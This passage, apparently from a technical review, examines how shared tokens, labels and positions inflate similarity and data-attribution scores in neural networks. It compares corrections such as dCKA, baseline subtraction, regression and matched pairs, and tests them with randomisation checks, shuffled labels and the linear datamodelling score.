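In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish trained pairs from random pairs. They trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each with the ImageNet network, expecting the early layers to be similar. They counted a pair as detected if its score exceeded the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding heavy noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling the weights within each layer.

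| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | dCKA, noise | dCKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction made a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 and almost none after that. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored far below the random ones even with dCKA. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really do differ because the two datasets contain different classes. The regression may also fail there because many nonlinear layers separate the activations from the pixels. Regressing out the previous layer's similarities, rather than those of the inputs, raised detection in block 5 from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks but lowered it in block 4 from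 100% to 42% against noisy ones.

They also tested the method on text by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They measured how similar each fine-tuned version was to the original model, and used a separate classifier to measure how similar each language's data was to the English data. One would expect the model to stay closer to the original after training on data more like the English data. The rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with dCKA. This result is encouraging but not firm, because it covers only four languages, even with ten training runs for each. In another test, which related the similarity of networks to how similarly they performed on corrupted images, dCKA raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

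### What the subtraction takes away

A network may correctly preserve similarities between its inputs. Two photographs of huskies have similar pixels partly because they show the same kind of dog, and a network that has learned to recognise huskies should also represent them similarly. The regression can't determine how much of the similarity between their representations comes from the pixels and how much comes from what the network has learned.

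Suppose a network's similarity matrix is $K = aK^0 + bL$, where $K^0$ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs and $L$ is the learned similarity. If the best linear prediction of $L$ from $K^0$ is $cK^0$, then regressing $K$ on $K^0$ gives the coefficient $\hat\alpha = a + bc$. Subtracting $\hat\alpha K^0$ removes both the passive part, $aK^0$, and $bcK^0$, the part of the learned similarity that the input similarities predict. The subtraction removes more of the learned similarity when the input similarities are better suited to the task.

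This drawback is smaller than it may seem when comparing whole networks. If the subtraction leaves anything behind, it leaves the same thing in two identical networks, so their dCKA is still 1. The drawback is more serious when comparing pairs of inputs, because the subtraction can lower the scores of exactly the pairs that a network should treat alike. Cui and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for their layer-by-layer variant, which discards information from all the earlier layers and eventually can't represent how similarly two networks behave.

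For text, much depends on how one measures input similarity. With word counts as $K^0$, the regression targets exact matches, and the learned closeness of "lazy" and "idle" mostly survives. With trained embedding vectors as $K^0$, it removes much of that closeness too. (Anyone who applies the same regression to gradient or loss scores has to make this choice as well.)

### Features that occur together

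Regression on overall similarity also can't detect when two networks rely on different parts of the same input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, gives the example of faces. Hair and eyes nearly always appear together in photographs of people. One network might use only the hair and another only the eyes, yet both would group the same photographs together, and CKA would rate the networks as similar.

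An experiment described in the survey used image inversion to separate such features. The researchers changed the pixels of one photograph until a network's activations matched those for a target photograph of something else. Ideally, this adds only the features that the network uses. CKA between this network and a second one dropped drastically when both were given the altered images.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, returned to this experiment to test the broader claim that robust networks, which are trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, all end up alike. In one inverted image, based on a photograph of a fish against a dark background, the robust networks added fins and fish texture but left out the darkness. Using four similarity measures, they confirmed that more robust networks had more similar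 representations of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For networks trained and tested on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, three of the four measures showed no significant trend. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, but the networks' predictions for ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. A high similarity score on one collection of photographs is therefore weak evidence about the networks in general, even when several measures agree.

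Small samples can also inflate the scores. In a comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks reported in the survey, similarity generally fell as the number of images grew relative to the number of units, then settled. Simple algebra shows that two networks with completely unrelated Gaussian activations, each with $d$ units and measured on $n$ inputs, have an expected CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$. With eight times as many units as inputs, that is 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the figure, but not to zero.

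### Do different models converge?

This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under the hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a common model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes text and the other processes images. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width and depth both inflate similarity scores. Greater width raises the ratio of units to inputs, which inflates the scores. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and the highest of many chance scores rises with the number of comparisons.

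Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network, so that the photograph of a bridge might line up with the caption for a parrot, and recomputes the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the best again. A CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.85 would thus become 0.33.

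Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are.

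Their calibration does not address the confound that Cui and colleagues describe. Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all, and two random networks are related if both preserve the inputs' similarities. With enough texts like "lazy cook" and "lazy river", the random networks would easily pass the test, because each shuffle breaks up the pairs that share words.

Shared words might also explain some of the agreement between neighbours. The language models' vectors were averages over all the tokens of a text, which makes them sensitive to word overlap, and captions that share words often belong to photographs that look alike. Some agreement might therefore exist before training. But the captions were the same for every language model, so overlap alone doesn't readily explain why agreement increased with the models' ability. Measuring agreement in untrained versions of the models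 would show how much of it exists before training.

### The same word in an untrained transformer

Inside a single transformer, the confound begins with the individual token. Residual connections carry the token's embedding upwards. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the layers add a vector of length $c$ that depends on the context and points in an unrelated direction in each sentence. The two vectors for "lazy" in the kitchen and river sentences then have an expected cosine of

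$$\frac{1}{1+c^2}$$

while the vectors for two different words have an expected cosine of zero. If $c$ is one half, the cosine for "lazy" is 0.8, and even if the context contributes as much as the word itself, it is 0.5. In practice the added vectors aren't wholly unrelated. A random feed-forward layer applies the same function in both sentences, so similar vectors going in tend to give similar vectors coming out.

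Averaging a network's vectors over a sentence roughly preserves which words the sentence contains, which can be enough to make an untrained network appear to have learned something about the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, gives 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the averaged activations predicted whether the reviews were positive or negative with better-than-trivial accuracy. A word such as "dreadful" would have had the same random embedding in every review, so the classifier could learn which embeddings went with negative reviews.

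### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The largest test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these to reconstruct a language model's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which can be active at once. They hope that each latent will correspond to one feature the model uses, such as legal language or DNA sequences. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so another language model usually explains them. It reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a description. A model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. The latent gets a high interpretability score if these judgements are accurate.

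Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at its original random initialisation;
- a model with new random weights in every matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
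- a model with new random weights everywhere except in the trained embedding and output matrices;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores on the activations were also often similar for trained and randomised models.

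Consistent token vectors are a plausible reason. If "lazy" has nearly the same vector everywhere, an autoencoder can devote a latent to it, and "the word lazy" is an easy description to write and check. The results for models with new random embeddings show that the vectors needn't carry any learned meaning. The control, in which a trained model receives random noise instead of its usual embeddings, fits this explanation but can't prove it, because the noise also prevents the model from doing its normal computations.

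Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained model from the random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated it, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their latents stayed tied to particular tokens. But high entropy doesn't prove abstraction, because the control with inconsistent vectors had high entropy throughout.

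They argue that a high average score doesn't establish that autoencoders find anything beyond token identity in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. Their toy experiments suggest that some of what an autoencoder finds may also come from the text's statistics, because a random layer can preserve a sparse pattern in its inputs and may even make it sparser. Earlier work on chess, where sparse patterns in the input needn't match useful concepts, found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

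The later paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. It used activations from trained Gemma and Llama models but held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether individual latents matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using latents to edit the model's behaviour.

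The results add to the doubts about the scores, but an autoencoder under one of the restrictions could still learn a great deal. That restriction required each latent's direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with an entirely different, learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The language models were also fully trained, so the scores can't be used to determine how much of what the latents captured came from training and how much came from the words themselves.

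## How can the confound be removed?

A similarity score adds the similarity that training produced to the similarity two inputs would have in any network, and researchers see only the total. There are at least five ways to separate them. Each makes a different assumption about how shared symbols raise a score, and each can remove some of the similarity that training produced along with the confound.

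### Leaving the tied parameters out

The simplest correction is to skip the tied rows. For a gradient product or an influence function, the program omits the embedding table, the output matrix or both, and sums over the remaining parameters. For a covariance of losses, the sampler holds those rows at their trained values, as Kreer and colleagues did when they varied only the attention weights. Either way, the direct path through these rows contributes nothing.

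For influence functions, there are two versions of this correction. Let $\tilde H$ be the damped Hessian, $E$ the tied rows and $B$ all the other parameters. A program could invert the whole matrix and then ignore the rows' entries, or it could ignore the rows first and invert only the block for $B$. The results differ whenever the two groups interact:

$$(\tilde H^{-1})_{BB} = \left(\tilde H_{BB} - \tilde H_{BE}\tilde H_{EE}^{-1}\tilde H_{EB}\right)^{-1} \neq \tilde H_{BB}^{-1}$$

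Inverting only the block for $B$ estimates influence in a network whose word vectors are frozen. This corresponds to holding the word vectors fixed in a sampler. EK-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices, so the two versions give the same result under it. Neither version gives the full effect of removing a text from the training data of a network whose word vectors were trained.

Leaving out the embedding table does not remove the indirect effect of a shared word, because the layers above still receive identical vectors for it. In the small averaging classifier, leaving out the table hardly changed the expected cosine. No other layer is reliably better to use instead, since the best choice in Vitel and Chhabra's experiments depended on the model and the scoring method.

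Skipping the rows also discards information about context, such as how the two uses of "lazy" differ in the comments that Yeh and colleagues compared. Their milder shortcut keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. They note that this stops unimportant words from dominating a score through repetition.

In models with weight tying, omitting the shared matrix also removes the output layer's gradient. A program can avoid this by computing the lookup and softmax parts of the gradient separately and omitting only the lookup part.

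### Four sentences with a known answer

The next three corrections work on the finished scores, so a small matrix is enough to compare them. Take these four sentences:

- Kitchen: "He never cooks because he is lazy"
- River: "We spent a lazy afternoon by the river"
- Flatmate: "My idle flatmate leaves dirty plates"
- Swim: "They swam in that river every summer"

Suppose a trained network gives them the following similarity scores. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

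| | Kitchen | River | Flatmate | Swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| River | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Flatmate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Swim | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |

Every pair of different sentences has a base score of 0.10. A shared word adds 0.30, and so does a learned connection. Kitchen and Flatmate are both complaints about someone's laziness, and the network has learned to connect them although they have no word in common. River and Swim have a learned connection and also share the word "river". Kitchen and River share the word "lazy" but have no learned connection. A perfect correction would remove the 0.30 for a shared word, so Kitchen–Flatmate and River–Swim would have the same score, and Kitchen–River would score the same as the three unrelated pairs.

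### Dropping pairs, or matching them

One option is to delete every pair that shares a token or a label. Adam and colleagues did this for labels when they drew their map of ImageNet, and Lee and colleagues did it for identical tokens. In the example, Kitchen–River and River–Swim disappear. Kitchen–Flatmate correctly remains at 0.40, well above the unrelated pairs at 0.10. But River has lost its only real neighbour, so it would look like an outlier on a map, even though the similarity of a deleted pair is unknown rather than low.

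Deleting pairs that share symbols removes both the direct and the indirect path in the remaining pairs, but only for the symbols checked. It does not remove the effect of shared positions, or of different tokens with similar vectors. If a study compares losses on single tokens and checks only those tokens, the surrounding words can still match.

Strict deletion is also impractical for longer texts. If two randomly chosen words match one time in a hundred, and matches are independent, about 37% of pairs of ten-word sentences have no word in common. For thirty-word sentences, only about one pair in 8,500 has none. A usable rule would therefore delete only pairs that share a fairly rare word, and pairs that share only common words would remain.

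Matching keeps the overlapping pairs and compares each with others that overlap equally. River–Swim and Kitchen–River both share one word, and their scores differ by 0.30. Kitchen–Flatmate shares no words and scores 0.30 higher than the unrelated pairs. Both differences are correct, and if the matching is exact, they don't depend on any formula for how overlap affects scores. But matching can't show whether River–Swim or Kitchen–Flatmate has the stronger learned connection, because those pairs have different overlaps.

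In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) made a complete set of such comparisons. They took 407 words with at least two meanings from texts in which people had marked each word's meaning. They paired sentences in four ways, with the same or a different word and the same or a different meaning, and compared the activations of feed-forward units at those words. In nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama-2 70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Among these models, the newest of which dates from 2023, the larger ones still needed a control for overlap.

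Researchers can also match training texts instead of pairs. For each influential sentence, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* draws a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency. Retraining without the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without the matched ones for all 15 grammatical phenomena, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Matching on frequency does not control for which words a sentence shares with the test sentences, but the study also tested removing the sentences with the highest BM25 scores, which measure that overlap. This lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences, even though the influential sentences scored only about half as high on BM25. Word overlap alone therefore can't explain the influence.

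*Under the Influence* contrasts nearly identical test sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". This cancels the words they have in common but leaves the word that differs, here the pronoun, so a sentence can still get a high contrast score just by sharing that one word. For pairs like these, all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the grammatical construction in question, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. BM25 matches words without analyzing grammar, and the pronoun was almost the only word left to match.

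### Subtracting an untrained network

Baseline subtraction repeats the measurement on untrained networks with the same architecture and removes their average. With $S(w)$ for the similarity matrix at weights $w$, and $w_0^{(1)}, \ldots, w_0^{(M)}$ for $M$ random initialisations, the corrected matrix is

$$D = S(w) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S\big(w_0^{(m)}\big)$$

The average must be over the matrices rather than the weights, because the averaged weights would be close to zero. A single random network adds chance similarities of its own. Averaging over $M$ seeds shrinks these in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so 100 seeds reduce them tenfold.

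This method is attractive because it doesn't require a list of the confounds. The untrained matrix includes the effects of shared tokens, labels, positions and the architecture, whether they act by the direct path or the indirect one. But subtraction assumes that these effects contribute the same amount after training as before.

Suppose the untrained average in the example is 0.15 for pairs that share a word and 0.05 for the rest. After subtraction, Kitchen–River scores 0.25, still five times the score of an unrelated pair, and River–Swim still scores far above Kitchen–Flatmate (0.55 against 0.35). A shared word added 0.10 to the score before training and 0.30 afterwards, so the subtraction removed only a third of its effect.

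Real differences in scale can be much larger. In a two-class classifier, the residual product for two examples with the same label is 0.5 before training. Once the network gives each correct answer a probability of 99%, the product is 0.0002, which is 2,500 times smaller. Subtracting the raw untrained matrix from the raw trained one then leaves little except the untrained matrix with its signs reversed, unless the activations grow enormously.

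Cosines avoid this extreme, but a cosine of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in both networks. Trained transformers often give high cosines even to unrelated tokens because their activations point in similar directions. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured 500 random pairs of non-overlapping tokens for reference. Covariances of losses have a further problem because random weights are not at a minimum of the loss, so a sampler that favours low loss begins to train the network that is meant to stay untrained.

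One remedy is to multiply the baseline by a factor before subtracting it. In the example the right factor is 3, which gives 0.25 for both learned pairs and −0.05 for all the others. The usual ways of choosing the factor overestimate it. Standardising both matrices to the same spread amounts to a factor of 4.7, and a least-squares fit with an intercept gives 3.75. Both methods count some of the variation from learning as part of the baseline.

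A better estimate of the factor comes from pairs that people judge to be unrelated in meaning. The gap between Kitchen–River and Kitchen–Swim is 0.30 in the trained network and 0.10 in the untrained one, so the factor is 0.30/0.10 = 3. A single factor may not suit every word, though, because training changes the rows of common words much more than those of rare ones.

Even with the right factor, subtraction may remove something the trained network uses. For example, an image network may recognise lemons partly through colour similarities that aren't learned, since a random network would also show them.

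### Regressing scores on measured overlap

Regression estimates the size of the effect from the trained scores themselves. For a classifier of texts, a reasonable equation is

$$S(z,z') = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 W A + \beta_4 P + \beta_5 \log(n n') + \varepsilon(z,z')$$

where the terms are as follows:

- $W$ is the overlap in words, the sum of a rarity weight such as IDF over the tokens that both texts contain.
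- $A$ is agreement in labels, which equals 1 for the same label and $-1/(K-1)$ for different ones, with $K$ classes.
- $P$ is the number of positions at which both texts have the same token.
- $n$ and $n'$ are the lengths of the texts in tokens.

Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is the corrected score. Cui and colleagues use the same operation in dCKA to regress out the similarity of the raw inputs, but the regression here has a separate term for each kind of overlap.

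The product $WA$ is easy to forget and can matter more than any other term. In an untrained two-class classifier, the effect of a shared word changes sign when the labels differ. If half the pairs agree in label, the effects cancel, so an equation without the product would remove almost none of the shared word's effect.

Text length needs a term because scaling gradients to length 1 gives extra weight to single words in short texts. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the most influential sentences for factual questions had no finite verb (e.g. "Buenos Aires, October 23."), which the paper attributes to this scaling. Dividing $W$ by $\sqrt{nn'}$ models the effect more directly than a separate length term.

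The rarity weights should also suit the method. IDF falls too slowly with frequency to match a lightly damped influence function, and an equation for plain gradient similarity might need separate coefficients for rare and common words.

Regression blocks both confounding paths only to the extent that its equation models them. It misses unmeasured similarities, such as the one between "cook" and "cooks", and effects that are not additive. Its precision is also easy to exaggerate because the pairs are not independent. A thousand texts make 499,500 pairs, but each text appears in 999 of them, so error bars should come from resampling texts rather than pairs.

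In the four-sentence example, only $W$ varies, and it is the same for both overlapping pairs if "lazy" and "river" are equally rare. The residual is then each pair's score minus the average score for pairs with the same overlap. That average is 0.55 for pairs that share a word and 0.175 for pairs that don't.

| Pair | Trained score | Pairs with a shared word dropped | Untrained average subtracted | Regression residual | Learned part |
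|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen–Flatmate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| River–Swim | 0.70 | deleted | 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| Kitchen–River | 0.40 | deleted | 0.25 | −0.150 | 0 |
| Each unrelated pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0 |

The methods disagree about both overlapping pairs. Subtraction ranks River–Swim first and suggests that the network has learned some connection between Kitchen and River. Regression ranks Kitchen–Flatmate first and puts Kitchen–River below pairs with nothing in common. Dropping the overlapping pairs leaves both unranked.

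### Over-correction

The regression went wrong because shared words and learned connections tend to occur together. One of the two pairs that share a word has a learned connection, compared with one of the four that don't. The estimated effect of a shared word is therefore

$$0.30 + 0.30 \times \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) = 0.375$$

instead of 0.30. Part of the learned similarity counts as an effect of the word, and the residual for River–Swim is too low as a result.

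Natural text has the same pattern, since two articles that both mention a "mortgage" are more likely than average to be about the same thing. More data would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. In the extreme case, where every pair that shares a word has a learned connection and no other pair does, all the residuals would be zero, and no analysis of the trained scores alone could separate the two causes.

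A researcher can reduce the bias by estimating the coefficient from pairs whose meanings are known to be unrelated and applying it to all pairs. Kitchen–River and the three unrelated pairs give a coefficient of 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 for each shared word leaves both learned pairs at 0.40 and all the others at 0.10, which are the correct values. This method requires people to judge first which pairs are unrelated.

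Ait Hou and Hwa tried removing word identity from the activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's own. They then found the main directions of these differences and deleted them. Deleting 20 directions, at most 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between the same word with different meanings and different words with the same meaning by 37–51%, and deleting 50 reversed it.

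If only meaning counted, synonyms should score higher, so the reversal isn't necessarily over-correction, and the size of the gap doesn't indicate when to stop. The method also deletes some of what the network has learned about a word, because the differences it removes between a word and its synonym include differences in meaning, such as the hint of blame in "lazy" that "idle" can lack. Ait Hou and Hwa also correct scores for individual units, which requires texts labeled with word meanings. They describe doing this without labels as an open problem.

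Over-correction can remove the evidence needed to trace training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* trains a language model on invented facts, for example that a function with a new name always returns a certain value. It then tests the model with a question about the function in a format that none of the supporting documents use. Word matching does well because the function's name appears in both the question and those documents. A regression that gives rare words the most weight would therefore lower the scores of the correct documents.

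The same study adds distractors that copy the question's format but describe a different function. These distractors reduced the recall of TRAK, an attribution method that compresses gradients by random projection, to almost zero. The distractors share mostly common wording with the question, and a rarity-weighted correction gives such wording little weight. The correction would therefore penalise the supporting documents more than the distractors in this setting.

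A more successful approach kept the shared name and reduced the noise around it. The study scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. It also replaced the usual loss, $-\log p$, with $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, whose gradient does not vanish when $p$ is near 1. Together, these changes raised the recall of plain gradient products from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting with distractors.

### A separate vocabulary for each dataset

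Someone who trains the network can prevent the overlap instead of correcting for it. Before training, they give each dataset or context its own copy of the vocabulary, with separate embedding and output rows. The "lazy" of online comments and the "lazy" of travel writing then start as unrelated random vectors, so neither path connects them at the start, and any similarity that later develops between their rows comes from training. Adam and colleagues used this design for arithmetic, and Kallini and colleagues used a version of it for pairs of languages.

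Texts within the same dataset still overlap, and texts from different datasets still share positions and usually start and end tokens. If a classifier has one output layer for all the datasets, the texts also share its label rows.

Separate vocabularies also change what the network learns. In experiments by Kallini and colleagues, models with separate vocabularies lost transfer between languages. Each copy of a word is trained on only one dataset's uses of it, so rare words have even fewer examples per copy. The embedding table also grows with the number of copies. Ten copies of BERT-base's table would hold 230 million parameters, more than twice as many as the entire original model.

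The design can even create the separation a researcher hopes to measure. Adam and colleagues note that separate vocabularies are enough for their network to identify which operation to perform. A network that can identify the source of every input from its tokens may develop separate mechanisms more easily than one that must infer the task from context.

### Choosing a correction for the question

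Keeping the tied rows and leaving the scores uncorrected is usually the best way to predict the effect of removing a training text, since a shared row can carry real influence. Contrasts and matched controls are still useful for testing whether a score reflects the behaviour of interest or just wording common to many texts.

Leaving out tied parameters has no effect on similarity scores computed from activations, because those scores contain no gradients. An untrained baseline can show what training added, if the researcher can justify the baseline's scale. Regression is better for describing how much of the similarity is associated with shared words.

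Questions about learned mechanisms need the strictest control. If the network has not been trained yet, separate vocabularies give the cleanest comparison. For an existing network, matched pairs need the fewest assumptions, and dropping overlapping pairs is a quick first check. Regression can cover every pair, but a low residual for two texts that share a word is weak evidence that the network has learned no connection between them.

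| Correction | What it closes | What it leaves | Real effect it may delete | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out tied rows or hold them fixed | Direct path | Indirect path | Influence through the rows, and context in their gradients | Checking how much of a score comes from the direct path |
| Drop overlapping pairs | Both paths, for the symbols checked | Positions and similar but different tokens | Learned similarity between texts that share words | First check for a common mechanism |
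| Match pairs on overlap | Both paths, among equally overlapping pairs | Differences in overlap that the matching misses | Little, but it cannot rank pairs with different overlaps | Common mechanisms in an existing network |
| Subtract an untrained average | Both paths, if the scale is right | Effects that grow during training | Similarity present from the start that the network uses | What training added to activations |
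| Regress on overlap | Both paths, as far as the equation describes them | Unmeasured and non-additive overlap | Learned similarity that accompanies shared words | Describing activations, or screening many pairs for mechanisms |
| Separate vocabularies | Both paths for words, between datasets | Positions, special tokens and overlap within a dataset | Transfer through shared rows | Common mechanisms in a network trained for the purpose |

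## How can a correction be tested?

A correction can fail by leaving in similarity that comes from shared symbols or by removing similarity that comes from training. Checking for both failures requires inputs or networks for which the right answer is clear in advance. The available tests range from ones that need little compute, which can only expose a bad correction, to ones that require training networks for the purpose.

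### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it, the researcher computes the map for a trained network, then again after randomising the network's weights, either all at once or one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. Some popular methods failed the test, including guided backpropagation.

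The same test works for similarity scores. Scoring the same pairs in several untrained networks shows what the architecture and the overlap produce without training. If the trained and untrained similarity matrices are highly correlated, much of the apparent structure was there before training. A low correlation is less informative because training changes the signals that multiply a shared row, so overlap could still dominate a trained matrix that barely correlates with an untrained one.

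Research on saliency maps has found similar problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that maps can stay misleadingly similar after randomisation because structure in the input survives it. In a text model, that structure includes which tokens match. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can also fail the randomisation test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

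A corrected score should show no trace of overlap in an untrained network. This test is useful for regression, which may use the wrong equation, but not for baseline subtraction, which passes almost automatically because it removes the untrained average.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent for data attribution in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and used attribution scores from randomly initialised networks to find the flipped labels. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all did better than chance. Zhang and colleagues present using untrained networks as a way to save computation, but their result also means that finding wrong labels is weak evidence that a score reflects learning. A random network gives similar images similar activations, and the loss uses the labels,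 so a cat labelled "dog" can stand out from other cats without any training.

### Shuffling the labels

Untrained networks also differ from trained ones in the size of their weights and activations. A second network trained on shuffled labels gives a closer comparison. It uses the same inputs, number of examples per label and training procedure, but the labels are randomly assigned to inputs, so the network can fit the training data only by memorising it.

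A network trained on shuffled labels must fit them, or it will resemble an untrained network. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) trains a network on such labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%, while its accuracy on new images stays no better than guessing.

Suppose the shuffle gives the label "terrier" to a photograph of a bridge and another of a spoon. The shared label will probably make their gradients similar, and a good correction should remove that similarity. If two photographs of terriers with different shuffled labels still score as similar, the similarity comes from the images themselves or from features that help with memorising, not from learning the category.

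Memorising is still a kind of learning, though, so similarity in a shuffled-label network doesn't have to come from overlap.

A language model has no separate labels to shuffle. The nearest equivalent is to shuffle the words within each text, which preserves word overlap and removes most of the grammar but leaves the topic recognisable.

### Same meaning, different words

To test a correction on an existing network, a researcher can choose sentence pairs that are similar in meaning but not in wording, or the reverse. If the question is about learned mechanisms, a corrected score should rank the kitchen sentence closer to "My idle flatmate leaves dirty plates" than to the sentence about a lazy afternoon by the river. Paraphrases and translations provide more pairs with similar meanings, and unrelated sentences built around the same words provide more pairs with similar wording. A test needs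 both kinds, because a correction that reduced every score to zero would still score the unrelated sentences correctly.

Paraphrases often keep many of the original words. Hinterleitner and colleagues regard matching paraphrases to their originals as a necessary condition for reliable influence rankings, and their gradient method matched 99.3% of them. In some of the few failures, the paraphrasing model had carried out an instruction rather than rewording it, for example by translating a German sentence instead of rephrasing the request to translate it. These matches probably failed because the text no longer had the same words.

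Translations have fewer words in common, although names and numerals often stay the same. Kallini and colleagues removed even those matches in some bilingual models by giving each language a separate vocabulary. In all six language pairs, tokens with similar meanings still had more similar activations than tokens with different meanings. The gap was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 5.1 in models that shared either all the tokens common to both languages or only those with similar meanings. Activations can therefore reflect some similarity of meaning without shared rows, but much less than with them.

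Kreer and colleagues found a match between "She" and "elle". One could turn illustrations like this into a test by choosing translation pairs from a dictionary beforehand and comparing them with random pairs of equally common words. The same pairs should also be run through an untrained network, because sentences of similar length share positions even when they are in different languages.

### Retraining and the linear datamodelling score

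If a score is supposed to predict the effect of training data, the direct test is to change the data and retrain. The standard way to summarise the result is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, $S_1, \ldots, S_M$, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output $m(S_j)$ on a test example $z'$.
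3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau(z, z')$ of the training examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the outputs and the sums.

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z') = \rho\left(\{m(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,z')\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

The final figure is an average over test examples. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained networks are enough.

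Random variation between training runs lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that if each subset gets $R$ training runs, the ordinary correlation shrinks to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. With one run per subset, the classifier's correlation would be less than half its true value, and even with five runs it would be 77% of it. A low score may therefore reflect a noisy network rather than a poor attribution method.

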